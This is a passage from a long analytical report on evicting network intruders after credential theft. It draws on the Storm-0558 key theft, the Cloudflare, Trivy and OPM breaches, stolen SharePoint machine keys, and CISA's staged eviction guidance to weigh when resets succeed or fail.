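Microsoft's sequence is easier to believe. It also fits Wiz's finding that the key was still on the published list on 27 June but gone by 5 July. Something may have interrupted the group on 24 June, since the Board records no access at the State Department after that day, but the Board describes no separate measure that would explain this.

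### Signs that the group had lost its access

Unlike many intruders in the earlier cases, this group apparently did not keep its access after losing its credential. Once Microsoft had stopped accepting the stolen key and cleared the cached data, it almost immediately saw the group start phishing to break back into the mailboxes it had been reading.

Microsoft took the change of method as a sign that the group could no longer use any signing key. That inference is fairly strong, because someone who can forge a token for a mailbox has little reason to phish its owner for a password. It isn't conclusive, because phishing was already among the group's usual methods and a patient group might hold a second key in reserve. According to the Board, it remains unresolved whether the group took other keys. Microsoft guarded against that possibility by rotating other signing keys, for organisations as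 well as consumers.

The group seems not to have given up at once. Four of the servers that Microsoft identified as replaying tokens first appeared on 28 or 29 June, after the block on enterprise mail. The last server Microsoft observed went out of use on 4 July, about a day after the final step. The group may have been using its remaining consumer access, or just testing what still worked.

The revoked key then helped the defenders, because no Microsoft system was signing with it and anyone who used it had to be an intruder. Microsoft watched the group try and fail to make new tokens. It also searched its records for the key's signature to see how far the group's access had reached. The search worked for past activity too, since no Microsoft system had ever signed enterprise tokens with a consumer key. A discarded krbtgt key can expose an intruder in a similar way, but the log entry might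 be a false alarm, whereas Microsoft could be almost certain that it was seeing an intruder.

The circumstances were unusually good for a clean removal. Microsoft found no activity beyond reading and copying mail, so there were apparently no new accounts or altered trusts to track down. Nearly all of the group's access came from one key. A company with a stolen AD FS key may have to wait for outside partners to remove it, but Microsoft ran both the issuer and the mail services that accepted its tokens, so it could remove the old key from those services itself.

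### Other applications and cached keys

It is less certain that the removal was complete outside Microsoft's mail. Wiz concluded that the key could have signed tokens for many other applications, including SharePoint, Teams, OneDrive and other companies' applications that let people sign in with a personal Microsoft account. Some applications used by organisations might also have accepted the key if their developers had left out the same check that Microsoft's mail developers did. Applications that admitted users from only one organisation were not affected.

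Access to one of these applications could have outlasted the revocation if an intruder who was already inside had used the application's own functions to create a new credential, such as an access key, that did not depend on Microsoft's signing key.

The application might also have kept trusting the revoked key, because many verifiers save a copy of the published list of signing keys instead of fetching it at every sign-in. For example, a travel-booking site that saved the list on 20 June and never refreshed it would still accept a forged token in August, long after Microsoft's own services had begun to refuse it. Refreshing the list at least once a day, as Microsoft advises, would shorten the delay to about a day.

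Microsoft says the group used the key only to read mail. It told the Board that it based this conclusion on extensive log analysis and on tracking the group directly, and that the group seemed to have been selective to avoid detection. The Board noted Microsoft's confidence but agreed with Wiz that the key could have given access to other applications.

Wiz, which sells cloud security, showed what the key could do but reported no victim outside the mail services. Its argument still matters because Microsoft must have better evidence about its own services than about its customers' applications. A customer's application, such as the travel site, checks a token without contacting Microsoft, so Microsoft would have no record of a forgery there. According to Wiz, most applications also don't log which key signed a token. The group was after diplomats' mail, so most of these applications were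 unlikely targets, but many of their owners could not check whether someone had used a forged token.

### How the key was taken

Nobody has established how the group got the key. In September 2023, Microsoft published the explanation it thought most probable. The consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021, and the automatic snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump, had wrongly included the key. Staff then moved the dump to a less protected network to investigate the crash. Later, the group took over the account of an engineer who had access to the dump. Microsoft had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough.

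In March 2024 Microsoft added a correction, saying that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It had known of the error since soon after publication, and the Board criticised it for waiting six months to correct it. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that an operational mistake let the key leave the signing system and that the group reached the key through the engineer's account.

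The group did take over that account. The engineer worked for Affirmed Networks, a company that Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. After the purchase, Microsoft supplied corporate credentials for use on the same device. The group captured a token and replayed it to enter Microsoft's network as the engineer sometime between April and August 2021. Once inside, it looked for documents about identity systems.

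Microsoft connects the two intrusions because it knows of no other time that this group entered its network. The group's interest in identity systems makes the connection more plausible, but the Board found that Microsoft had no direct evidence for it.

How the group got the key affects what can be learned from the case about initial credentials. If Microsoft is right, the group got in with the engineer's token and lost that access in 2021, but the key it had stolen still opened mailboxes in May 2023. If the group got the key without first breaking into Microsoft's network, for example by breaking the cryptography, the key may have been the initial credential, in which case revoking it and the tokens derived from it was enough to evict the group.

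Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including one that the group had a quantum computer capable of breaking public-key cryptography. For each hypothesis, a team tried to show how the theft could have happened, that it could not happen the same way now, and that Microsoft would detect it today. This approach is sensible because it can close the gap the group used without anyone knowing which one it was, but it fails if the real route isn't among the 46. The Board regarded the unexplained loss of a key as far more serious than an explained one because the company cannot know whether it has closed the way in.

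### Changes to key storage

Microsoft replaced the consumer keys in 2023 with new ones from more isolated systems. Its *Securing our future* (April 2025), a report on its company-wide security programme, says the company has since moved the signing keys for both sign-in systems into hardware security modules and a protected part of Windows, with automatic rotation. A hardware security module is a device that signs with a key without releasing it. If a signing program never holds the key in its memory, a crash dump of that program cannot contain the key.

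By then the consumer signing service also ran on confidential virtual machines, which encrypt their memory while running, and Microsoft was moving the Entra ID service to them too. Microsoft said these improvements help against the methods it suspects the group used in 2023, but it doesn't know the actual method.

Even with better key storage, an intruder who took control of the signing service might be able to make it sign forged tokens. But they would need to keep that control for as long as they wanted new tokens, and could not take a copy of the key and use it two years later.

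The validation error needed a separate repair because it did not depend on how keys were stored. According to Wiz, Microsoft added the missing check to its official library for outside developers on 12 July 2023. Microsoft has also been moving its own applications to standard libraries. In April 2025, a single library checked 90% of the Entra ID tokens for Microsoft's applications. According to Microsoft's summary of its November 2025 report, its standard libraries checked more than 94% of these tokens, and about 95% of the machines that sign Entra ID tokens had moved to confidential computing. Microsoft was also narrowing what individual keys could sign for, which would reduce the harm from another theft.

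In July, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reported that 98.7% of credentials were isolated within their own environment, up from about 98% in November. This should make it harder for an intruder to use a credential from one part of the company to enter another. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) adds that three of the programme's objectives have reached their target state.

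Microsoft reported these figures itself, and they measure how widely it has applied each protection. In November 2025, non-standard code still checked fewer than 6% of tokens. That small share may still matter, because in 2022 one missing check in the mail systems was enough to expose enterprise mail.

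## How often intruders return after a reset

Storm-0558 apparently lost its access to Microsoft's mail services after Microsoft blocked one stolen key and cleared what depended on it, so revocation can work. Famous cases are a poor guide to whether it rarely does.

To judge whether revoking the initial credential rarely evicts an intruder, we need to know the share of all such revocations after which the intruder still had access. "Rarely" would be fair if 900 of 1,000 intruders kept access, but wrong if only 100 did, even if those 100 did most of the damage.

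### What counts as a return

An intruder who returns through a newly discovered software flaw has had to break in again, so the return isn't evidence that the reset failed. This is different from returning with a password that nobody changed, because in that case the intruder never really lost access.

A company can also miss an intruder's return if it stops watching too soon. Sophos' *Crimson Palace* describes three sets of spying activity inside one organisation that all stopped in August 2023, one of which resumed several weeks later. The pause may have had nothing to do with a reset, but a company that had reset its passwords that August and stopped looking after a fortnight would have counted the reset as a success.

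How a case can be interpreted also depends on what the defenders revoked. If a company resets every password, deletes every unfamiliar account and never sees the intruder again, nobody can tell whether resetting the first password would have been enough. If the intruder stays anyway, resetting only the first password would presumably have failed too.

### The nearest figures

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations from 2025. None of its main statistics measures the share of intruders who kept their access after a reset, though two are easy to mistake for that figure.

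One is dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before anyone detects them. The median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The count stops at detection, which normally comes before any reset, so it shows how long intruders had to collect other credentials but not how long they keep access after a reset. Defenders detected 41.5% of the intrusions within a week, while about 38% went undetected for more than a month. The median for espionage was 122 days.

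The other is "prior compromise", Mandiant's term for cases where one group gets in through a foothold that a different group established. Often the first group specialises in breaking in and sells the access. Prior compromise was the way in for 10% of the intrusions whose starting point Mandiant could identify, and for 30% of those involving ransomware, but these figures don't count returning intruders.

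These hand-offs still matter for resets because they now happen so fast. Kutscher (2026), in a blog summary also called *M-Trends 2026*, writes that the median time from first access to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original infection. So a company that revokes the first group's credential within ten minutes may already have a second intruder whose access doesn't depend on that credential.

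The most useful figures in *M-Trends 2026* cover what intruders did that could help them keep their access. A few are listed below, with the remedy for each action.

| What the intruder did | Share of cases | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed an account, for example by adding it to a more powerful group or registering a device | 18.7% | Undoing the change |
| Put a web shell, a hidden program for remote control, on a server | 14.8% | Deleting the program |
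| Created a new account | 10.2% | Deleting the account |
| Connected an application to a cloud service | 4.6% | Removing the application's access |
| Forged a golden ticket | 0.2% | Resetting krbtgt twice |

One intruder can do several of these things, so the shares overlap. Between 18.7% and 28.9% of cases involved a changed account, a new account or both, so Mandiant recorded neither in at least 71% of cases.

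That is weak evidence against a strong reading of "rarely". The rows on accounts would not include intruders who only copied other people's passwords or sessions, or those whose changes the investigators missed. Mandiant counted what intruders did but did not test whether those actions would have preserved their access after a reset.

The golden-ticket figure probably represents a single case. Mandiant's percentages rise in steps of about a quarter of a point, which suggests roughly 400 cases in total. Investigators may have missed other forged tickets, but these figures are no evidence that a typical intruder forges Kerberos tickets.

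Kutscher comes closest to stating how often intruders return, writing that malware planted on network devices such as routers "routinely survives standard remediation efforts". But Kutscher gives no count and is describing malware, which a password reset is unlikely to remove.

### Four credentials that Cloudflare missed

Many websites use Cloudflare's network for speed and protection. Cloudflare's staff sign in through Okta, an identity provider. On 18 October 2023, Cloudflare discovered that someone had attacked its systems using a token stolen from Okta. Two days later, Cloudflare (2023) reported that its rapid response had kept customers' information and systems safe.

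The Okta breach exposed thousands of Cloudflare's credentials, and the company meant to rotate them all. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that the company missed one service token and three service accounts because it wrongly believed they were unused.

An intruder began trying the token and service accounts on 14 November, almost four weeks after Cloudflare found the first attack. The next day, they used the token and one of the service accounts to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database. The service account had administrator rights in the database, and on 16 November the intruder used it to create a user account that looked like an ordinary employee's. Prince and colleagues say the intruder did this to keep access if Cloudflare removed the service account. On 22 November the intruder installed remote-control software on the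 server.

Cloudflare's security team received an automated alert at 16:00 on 23 November and deactivated the service account 35 minutes later. The team needed another 48 minutes to find and deactivate the account the intruder had created. The remote-control software was still on the server, and the intruder's last known activity came at 10:44 the next morning, about 18 hours after the first deactivation. Cloudflare removed the software just over an hour later.

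The intruder had access for ten days in all. They opened only 36 of about two million tickets in the bug database, but some of those described how Cloudflare rotated its secrets and how it had responded to the Okta breach.

Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, Cloudflare had replaced 99.8% of the exposed credentials. In a count of intrusions, though, this is still a case in which the intruder kept access. A company could replace nearly all the exposed credentials after every intrusion and still have a poor record of evicting intruders.

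### Trivy's incomplete rotation

Trivy, a free program maintained by Aqua Security, checks software for security flaws. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how attackers exploited a mistake in the project's GitHub automation in late February 2026 and took a token with extensive rights. On 1 March the Trivy team disclosed the incident and rotated its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked.

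On 19 March the attackers used such credentials to publish a version of Trivy that stole passwords and keys from the computers that ran it. The team contained this attack in about three hours. Three days later, the attackers published two more malicious versions and some of Aqua's internal code, which confirmed to Aqua that they had regained access. They had therefore kept some access for at least 18 days after the rotation, and returned after a second attempt to remove them.

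Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, an entry in a catalogue of security flaws, adds a possible explanation for the attack on 19 March. The team replaced its credentials over a few days instead of all at once, so the attackers could have used a token that still worked to copy the new credentials as the team created them. This would be the race in the earlier model. Nobody has shown that this happened, and an overlooked credential would explain the attack just as well.

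It is less clear how the attackers got back in on 22 March. During the attack on 19 March, they had tried to steal Trivy's credentials for Docker Hub, a site for distributing software, and the malicious versions of 22 March appeared there. But Aqua had not confirmed that the attempt succeeded.

### A think tank entered three times

One group of hackers broke into the same US think tank three times, according to Volexity's *Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (2020). Volexity, a security company, worked on all three incidents in late 2019 and 2020 and tied the group to the SolarWinds campaign.

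When Volexity first investigated the breach at a think tank, the hackers had several hidden ways in and had gone unnoticed for several years. After the think tank removed them, they returned through a flaw in its Exchange mail server. After another removal, they returned in June and July 2020 through SolarWinds Orion.

BloombergQuint's *Hacking Spree by Suspected Russians Included U.S. Think Tank* quotes Volexity's president, Steven Adair, as saying that investigators kept finding the hackers "returning because of a new vulnerability". The hackers came back after two removals, but this is a poor example of a failed reset because both removals may have worked if each return needed a new break-in.

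Near the end of the second incident, the hackers read a mailbox that required a second sign-in check through Duo. They had copied a secret key from the think tank's mail server, which let them produce a cookie that the server accepted as proof of a completed check. Volexity doesn't say when they copied the key, but if they did so during their first stay, it still worked after the first clean-up.

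The hackers needed both the key and the user's password to open the mailbox, so resetting the password would have stopped them unless they could guess the new one. Volexity therefore advises organisations to replace such keys after a break-in and to avoid new passwords that resemble the old ones, such as "Summer2020!" after "Spring2020!".

### The second intruder at the personnel office

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on federal employees, including background investigations for security clearances. SecurityWeek reports that OPM learned of an intruder in March 2014 and watched them until late May, when the intruder was getting too close to the systems that held those investigations.

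On 27 May, OPM carried out an operation it called the "Big Bang" to remove the intruder. *The OPM Data Breach* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2016, quoted in Krebs on Security, 2016) records that OPM was confident the operation had worked. But another intruder had entered on 7 May with credentials stolen from a contractor, and OPM had not noticed.

This intruder stayed until at least the following spring. CBS News reports that the intruder had created a back door into the network and later stole background investigations, personnel files and fingerprints. OPM did not detect the breach until April 2015, more than ten months after the Big Bang.

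How to count this case depends on whether the two intruders were working together. If they were not, OPM may have evicted the one it knew about and failed to detect the other. If they were, the Big Bang removed one of the group's two ways in and left the other. OPM called them unrelated, but the committee thought they were probably connected, according to Dark Reading's *OPM Breach Two Waves of Attacks Likely Connected, Congressional Probe Concludes*.

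### SharePoint keys that outlast the patch

In July 2025 several hacking groups exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, on servers that organisations ran themselves. They got in without a credential, so the equivalent of revoking one was installing Microsoft's patch, which closed the flaws.

Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the hackers had been copying the servers' machine keys. A SharePoint server uses these keys to check that data returned by a visitor's browser is data the server sent earlier. An intruder with the keys can forge such data, much as an intruder with a signing key can forge a token.

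Installing the patch doesn't change the keys, so Microsoft called it "critical" for customers to rotate them after patching and to restart the web server software. As with krbtgt, rotating them too early would let an intruder copy the new keys. One group, Storm-2603, had also set up scheduled tasks and altered parts of the web server, which would preserve its access after both the patch and the rotation.

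In July 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported a CISA warning that hackers were again stealing SharePoint machine keys, through newer flaws. The Stack's *Sharepoint attacks* adds that CISA urged organisations to inspect their servers by hand, because malicious modules left in the settings load again when the software restarts.

ComplexDiscovery's *SharePoint Attackers Are Stealing the Keys* describes stolen keys as a way for intruders to return long after an organisation has closed the flaws. The 2025 attacks show that this is possible, but Microsoft's report on them gives no count of intruders who came back to a patched server with a stolen key.

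### When one revocation is enough

Revocation was enough in one part of the Cloudflare case because the compromised account gave access to only one environment. The intruder used one of the four missed credentials to enter an Amazon cloud environment that had no access to Cloudflare's main network or customer data. Cloudflare revoked the service account and confirmed that nobody had tampered with the environment.

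Prince and colleagues trace all of the intruder's November access to four credentials that Cloudflare missed when it rotated the others in October. The rotated credentials apparently gave the intruder no access.

Resets should also work when someone steals a password but never uses it. In August 2022, three Cloudflare employees fell for a fake Okta sign-in page, and Cybersecurity Dive counts this among the attacks the company thwarted. If the attackers never got into an account, they had no session to keep and no chance to add a credential, so changing the three passwords would have been enough to keep them out.

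Early detection helps for much the same reason, but less than it once did. Against a phishing kit like Tycoon2FA, a reset has to end the session too, even if it comes only five minutes after the attack. With hand-offs taking 22 seconds, some victims have no time to act early.

Some intruders never try to stay. A thief who wants one copy of a customer list may take it on the first evening and not come back. If the company resets the password a week later, its records will show a successful eviction. A count of successful evictions would include many cases like this, in which the intruder had already left by choice.

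### Which cases become public

A company that resets a stolen password before the intruder takes any data has little reason to write about it, and the only record may be one line in a support log. If the intruder comes back and steals a million records, the company may have to notify its customers, and investigators may publish a detailed account.

Public reports can make resets seem to fail far more often than they do. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 companies each reset one stolen password, and that this removes the intruder in 900 cases and fails in 100. If 1% of the successes and half of the failures become public, readers will see 9 successes and 50 failures. They might conclude that resets fail about 85% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

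Mandiant's figures have a milder form of the same problem. An organisation is more likely to bring in outside investigators for an intruder who has reached its servers than for one employee's phished password. The share of all stolen credentials that lead to changed accounts is therefore probably lower than the 18.7% found in Mandiant's cases.

The opposite error also occurs, when a failed reset is counted as a success because nobody has noticed the failure. OPM believed for more than ten months that the Big Bang had cleared its network. Cloudflare published its account of a rapid and effective response while four of the exposed credentials still worked. If the later intruder had been more careful, that account might still be accepted.

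For ordinary phished passwords, the shortage of published successful resets is probably the larger of the two errors, because such cases are very common and few of the thieves are skilled spies. For espionage, undetected returns could well be the larger error. Intruders typically go unnoticed for four months before the first detection, so some can presumably go unnoticed after a reset.

A large cloud provider could get much closer to the true figure by taking a random sample of accounts whose passwords customers reset after a theft, and checking each one for months for old sessions, added devices and unfamiliar applications. It would still miss anything the intruder had gained outside its services.

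### What "rarely" can mean

Resetting an employee's password and ending the open sessions may well evict an intruder most of the time if the password was stolen only hours earlier and grants few rights, and no other machine is involved. The evidence does not show that revoking the initial credential rarely evicts intruders in general.

The cases support a narrower claim, that revoking the initial credential is unlikely to remove an intruder who has had the time and rights to obtain others. Even a much broader reset can fail if it misses something small. The first point rests mainly on how the techniques work, and the second on Cloudflare and Trivy, the two clearest cases, where defenders replaced far more than one credential but the intruders still had one that worked.

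Whether the claim holds depends on what the intruder has had time to do, which a defender often doesn't know on the day of the reset. Cloudflare's staff knew which company had lost their credentials and when, but were wrong about which of those credentials still mattered.

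## Eviction as one planned operation

A company that says it has evicted an intruder is claiming that every way back into its network is closed, including any it never found. A few quiet weeks don't prove this, because the company can't easily tell an intruder who has left from one who is waiting.

A quiet period after an eviction is weaker evidence of success when the intruder is patient. Suppose responders think there is an 80% chance that they have closed every route. If an intruder who was still inside would have a 50% chance of revealing themselves within 60 days, then 60 quiet days raise that figure to about 89%. If a more careful intruder would have only a 10% chance, the same 60 days raise it to about 82%. CISA told SolarWinds victims to keep watching after the eviction because these intruders had "demonstrated extreme patience".

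A failed attempt to return is better evidence of eviction than a lack of activity. When someone tries an old password or a ticket made with a discarded key and fails, the company learns that the route is closed and that the intruder wanted to use it. Storm-0558's return to phishing was a sign of this kind. But each failure is evidence about only one route, and the intruder may have others.

According to Goldstein (2021), in *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats*, CISA intended its guidance only to "reduce the likelihood" that an intruder keeps a foothold. Under the guidance, responders also report the remaining risk to their leaders after they finish the eviction.

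### Why an early reset can backfire

In September 2020, the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint advice on handling intrusions. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's version, *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), lists "preemptive credential resets" as a common mistake. The intruder probably has several credentials, or even the whole Active Directory database, and after a reset, according to the advisory, "will use other credentials, create new credentials, or forge tickets."

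In the earlier model, an early reset removes one item from H and gives the intruder a reason to start making new ones. It can also prompt them to hide their tracks or set off ransomware. The advisory similarly objects to blocking the intruder's servers early, because the intruder can cheaply set up new ones and the defenders lose sight of the ones they were watching.

It also warns against discussing the response on the compromised network, because an intruder who reads the security team's mail may learn the date of the operation. Google suggests that a recovery team start with notecards and move to an outside online service once it is sure no member's machine is compromised.

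The five agencies want companies to reset credentials only once the reset can cover every compromised account and device. If responders must limit the intruder before then without alerting them, the agencies suggest reducing the affected accounts' privileges. The intruder might take this for routine administration, though losing access to a useful server could make them suspicious. The advisory gives no figures on how often early resets backfire.

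### CISA's sequence

CISA's guidance of May 2021 for SolarWinds victims insists that responders complete its steps in order. It explains only some of the ordering, but most of the rest follows from how the techniques work. In outline:

1. **Map what trusts what.** Responders identify every system that shares a trust or a credential with the affected Orion server, and trace each exposed credential to the systems it opened. A system missing from this map will escape all the later steps.
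2. **Cut the network off from the internet.** Until this happens, the intruder can watch the work and copy each new secret.
3. **Reset krbtgt twice.** This invalidates golden tickets. The new keys can take a long time to reach every domain controller, so it helps to start early.
4. **Remove known implants,** meaning the intruder's hidden programs. Responders can do this while they wait for the krbtgt resets, but should leave network devices alone until the resets finish, because restarting those devices could interrupt them.
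5. **Rebuild compromised systems.** This has to come before staff set new passwords, or an implant could record the passwords as they type them.
6. **Rotate all secrets.** The list runs from administrators' passwords to the keys that protect network equipment.
7. **Separate the cloud from the internal network,** and repair the cloud side. The internal network holds secrets that open the cloud, so Mandiant also puts it first.
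8. **Revoke cloud tokens** once the privileged accounts are clean. An intruder who still controlled one of those accounts could simply sign in again.
9. **Verify.** Responders restart every server and workstation and check that each task reached each machine. Any machine that missed a step stays off the network.
10. **Reconnect and keep watching.**

Shaikh and Garg would place the krbtgt resets later, after the company has closed every back door. CISA can put them near the start because the disconnection keeps the intruder from copying the new keys by hand. But an undiscovered program on a domain controller could still save a new key and send it out when the network reconnects. If responders find such a program while rebuilding, they should reset krbtgt again, and CISA says that discoveries along the way may add tasks.

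Disconnecting the company's network also doesn't keep the intruder out of its cloud mail, which users can reach from other networks. An intruder with a copied AD FS signing key could keep reading that mail until responders repair the cloud side several steps later, so responders should assume that the intruder can read anything they send through it.

A laptop that is switched off during the eviction misses every change. CISA recommends leaving all machines on for as long as possible during the eviction, and suggests confining remote ones to a small, separate part of the network until someone has checked them. It also advises companies to make computers change their own passwords every two or three days until the eviction is complete, which limits silver tickets.

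### Two ways to undo the work

Suppose a company revokes everyone's cloud tokens at nine, but waits until eleven to remove a federated domain that the intruder had added. The intruder's tokens stop renewing at nine. At ten, the intruder uses the domain to sign in as the finance director, and Entra ID issues a new refresh token. Removing the domain at eleven prevents another sign-in through it, but the new token may keep working for months. If the company had removed the domain before revoking the tokens, the same two actions would have closed both routes.

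Mandiant and CISA order the steps slightly differently. Mandiant's plan revokes tokens only after removing the intruder's domains and the secrets they added to applications. CISA's list also deals with federation before tokens, but leaves the review of applications until afterwards. Mandiant's order looks safer, since an intruder could use an application with enough rights to create a new account before that review.

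The other mistake is to do the repairs from a machine the intruder controls. SpecterOps' *Domain of Thrones* (2023) repeats Microsoft's advice to work from a trusted device built from a clean source, because otherwise the responders may give the intruder a privileged workstation and account. SpecterOps adds that they should create new accounts for this work only. If an administrator resets 5,000 passwords from a compromised workstation, the intruder probably gets her own password and can use it to change the others again.

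### Days offline and months of work

CISA estimates that its procedure requires three to five days without an internet connection. A company that disconnects on Thursday evening might reconnect on Monday or Tuesday. Its staff would spend the weekend rebuilding servers, and nobody outside could reach its internal systems. The agency's briefing for executives, *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), calls full eviction "costly, highly challenging, and complex".

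After reconnecting, the company spends another 60 days working on administrators' accounts. For example, it gives administrators separate workstations and makes their highest privileges expire after a set time. CISA expects this to disrupt business too, because old programs and habits often depend on the broad rights the company is removing.

A company can stay partly online if it can identify every compromised machine and account and take them offline separately. Few victims of a long intrusion can do that, because an intruder with stolen credentials often looks like an ordinary user, according to CISA. CISA's *Disconnect Internet-facing Boundary Controllers* (2025) still favours disconnecting everything at once, which may catch the intruder off guard. It warns that any connection left open can reduce or eliminate the benefit.

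That entry belongs to CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool*, which the agency released in July 2025. A defender enters the techniques that investigators have found, and the tool returns a list of countermeasures from a database of more than 100, with the preparation and risks of each. In CISA's announcement, a senior official said that organisations had struggled to choose the right steps and put them in the right order. The tool helps with those problems, but only for techniques that investigators have already found.

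The tool separates "eradication", which removes malware and other technical traces, from "eviction", a coordinated effort to remove the intruder and prevent their return. Australia's government security manual similarly calls for organisations to carry out all their remediation "during the same planned outage" as far as possible, according to the control reproduced in myctrl.tools' *ISM-1732*.

Unlike the entries in CISA's tool that recommend waiting, *Block and Reissue Tokens* (2025) tells a company that suspects a stolen token to revoke it immediately and force a password reset. It calls the reset a temporary solution, because an intruder who could steal one token can probably steal the next, and it tells responders to trace how the theft happened. This appears to be the early reset that the five agencies had called a mistake.

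### Waiting to strike or acting at once

Responders have long disagreed about when to act. Those who favor waiting argue that partial action warns the intruder. In a 2020 book chapter on managing security crises, Google writes that it can be "catastrophic" to attempt a fix before fully investigating. An intruder who notices the response may go quiet, causing investigators to miss a foothold, or may destroy as much as they can on the way out. Google considers it a mistake to lock accounts or change passwords before the investigation ends, and says that reviews of past incidents rarely find that acting five minutes sooner would have helped. It makes an exception for imminent and clearly identifiable risks to vital systems, data or lives.

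By contrast, an interviewee in TechNadu's *Trial by Fire* compares an active intrusion to a burning building and says containment comes before investigation, because each minute of delay lets the intruder spread further and take more data.

*The Forgotten Factor* (2023), by incident responders at the security company WithSecure, is the most detailed attempt to settle the question. It traces the idea of a best moment to evict an intruder to a 2010 Mandiant report, and argues that people developed that advice for dealing with government spies and then applied it too widely. The responders had seen intruders go dormant after detection or partial containment in fewer than 1% of their cases, and all of those intruders were politically motivated.

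That figure probably understates the problem. A dormant intruder is hard to see, so one may have remained in some of the cases WithSecure counted as successful. The company also sells the kind of live monitoring it recommends. Even so, the low figure is believable for criminals, who make money by moving quickly and have little reason to sit in one network for months.

Intruders' speed is another reason to act early. WithSecure estimates that a team relying on evidence copied from machines after the event is at least four hours behind the intruder. It cites a 2022 finding by the security company CrowdStrike that intruders took an average of 84 minutes to move to another machine. Google Cloud, drawing on Mandiant's 2025 report, puts the median time between a ransomware group's entry and its detection at six days. A team that planned to investigate quietly for a fortnight would often find the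 files already encrypted.

Criminal groups now pass access to one another in seconds, so Mandiant advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as warnings of a second intruder and respond before that intruder starts working by hand. It also reports that ransomware groups now deliberately delete backups, so a company that waits may lose both its data and the backups it needs to rebuild.

If only one account has been phished and the company catches it early, the company should act at once, because there is little to plan for and waiting gives the intruder time to collect other credentials. WithSecure gives the example of an executive's compromised mailbox, where responders reset the password while the investigation continues. They should also end the open sessions.

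If data is leaving or ransomware looks close, the company should also act at once, but it should not assume that the work is finished. WithSecure calls this "best-effort" remediation. Responders might isolate the affected servers and reset every password that night, watch closely for any access they missed, and then carry out a fuller operation. WithSecure aims to be ready for a planned operation within 72 hours of detection. Responders should take particular care at weekends, since most criminals do their damage outside working hours.

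Waiting makes the most sense against a spy who has been present for months and is not about to destroy anything. WithSecure suggests that after three months of access, a few more days may do little extra harm if the intruder is idle, and a fuller map of the intrusion may prevent a failed eviction. The breached company has to be able to watch the intruder while it waits, and be ready to act if they start copying something important. Longer observation doesn't guarantee a complete map. OPM watched one intruder for about two months and still missed another.

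On the first day, most victims don't know which kind of intruder they have. WithSecure advises victims that lack strong investigators and are outside critical infrastructure to assume the motive is money until they learn otherwise. This is a sensible default, though it is based more on experience than data. WithSecure tried to build a calculator to help responders decide when to act against an intruder, but gave up partly because nobody had recorded the necessary figures.

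Whenever responders choose to act, they can prepare so that the eviction itself is brief. WithSecure advises them to decide in advance who will do each task, how, and how long it will take. If ten administrators working in parallel finish in one hour what would take one administrator ten, the intruder has nine fewer hours to notice and respond.

### Cleaning or rebuilding

Responders can remove the intruder's programs from an infected machine, or erase the disk and start again. In the 2004 column *Help*, Johansson, then a security manager at Microsoft, argued that only erasing the disk works for a completely compromised system. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *SANS ISC (once again) and Microsoft* endorsed this as best practice.

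After considering the alternatives, Johansson recommends that the defender "flatten and rebuild", which means reformatting the disk and reinstalling everything. Installing the missing update closes the hole but leaves whatever the intruder put in through it. Removing back doors works only if the defender finds them all, and a defender who finds no more may have looked in the wrong place. A virus scanner relies on the system to list the files present, and an intruder with full control can falsify that list. The intruder can also edit the logs, so the company may not know when the break-in happened or which backups predate it.

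He allowed a narrow exception for a machine infected only with a known virus, provided the virus has no back door and arrived in a way that no other attacker could have used remotely. A scanner can clean such a machine because the defender knows from other people's analysis exactly what to remove.

Readers objected that they didn't have enough backups to rebuild everything. Johansson answered in a second column with a way to save data from a compromised machine. The company restores its last trusted backup to a clean, isolated system, then starts the compromised machine from a separate disk so that the intruder's software isn't running. It compares the two sets of files and asks the owner of each changed file to confirm the change. He admitted that the process was painful. It would also be slow for a company with a million changed files, and an owner could easily approve a small change the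 intruder had made.

CISA is less absolute, asking responders to rebuild a machine if the intruder altered it. They may not need to if the intruder only read data there and the machine shows no sign of alteration. Johansson would reply that a well-hidden alteration leaves no sign. He is right about machines the intruder fully controlled, and it would be unwise to skip rebuilding a domain controller that an intruder has administered. For an ordinary laptop on which an intruder opened one file, CISA's rule avoids a great deal of work at a modest risk.

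Rebuilding everything can take much longer than the three to five days that CISA allows for disconnection. In slides for the Black Hat conference, LeMasters (2009) estimated that a complete shutdown and rebuild from trusted media would take one to four months, during which people couldn't work. LeMasters credited the full shutdown with "100% assurance". Rebuilding while the network stayed online would let people work, but the intruder could keep copying data and might compromise the new machines.

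Rebuilding machines alone may not evict an intruder, because reformatting a disk has no effect on a credential that the intruder has already copied. A company could rebuild every server and then restore its Active Directory database from a backup that contains the old krbtgt key and an account the intruder created. The intruder would still have access, even though every machine was clean. Rebuilding and rotating secrets solve different problems, and CISA's sequence includes both.

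Some equipment is hard to rebuild. For network devices that the Orion server managed, CISA has responders check the software against the manufacturer's known good version, reinstall it if possible, and restart the device. A restart may not help, because the malware that Mandiant found surviving standard clean-ups on such devices can also survive restarts. Ordinary security tools can't run on these devices, and intruders using one such malware program, Brickstorm, have stayed for nearly 400 days.

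A company can't reformat Entra ID either. Unless it moves to a new tenant, it has to clean the existing one by inspecting its accounts, applications and trusts and removing whatever doesn't belong. Johansson's objection to cleaning applies less strongly here because Microsoft runs the underlying system. An intruder who is only a customer's administrator can disguise an account but can't normally hide it from the list.

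## What theory says about recovering from a full compromise

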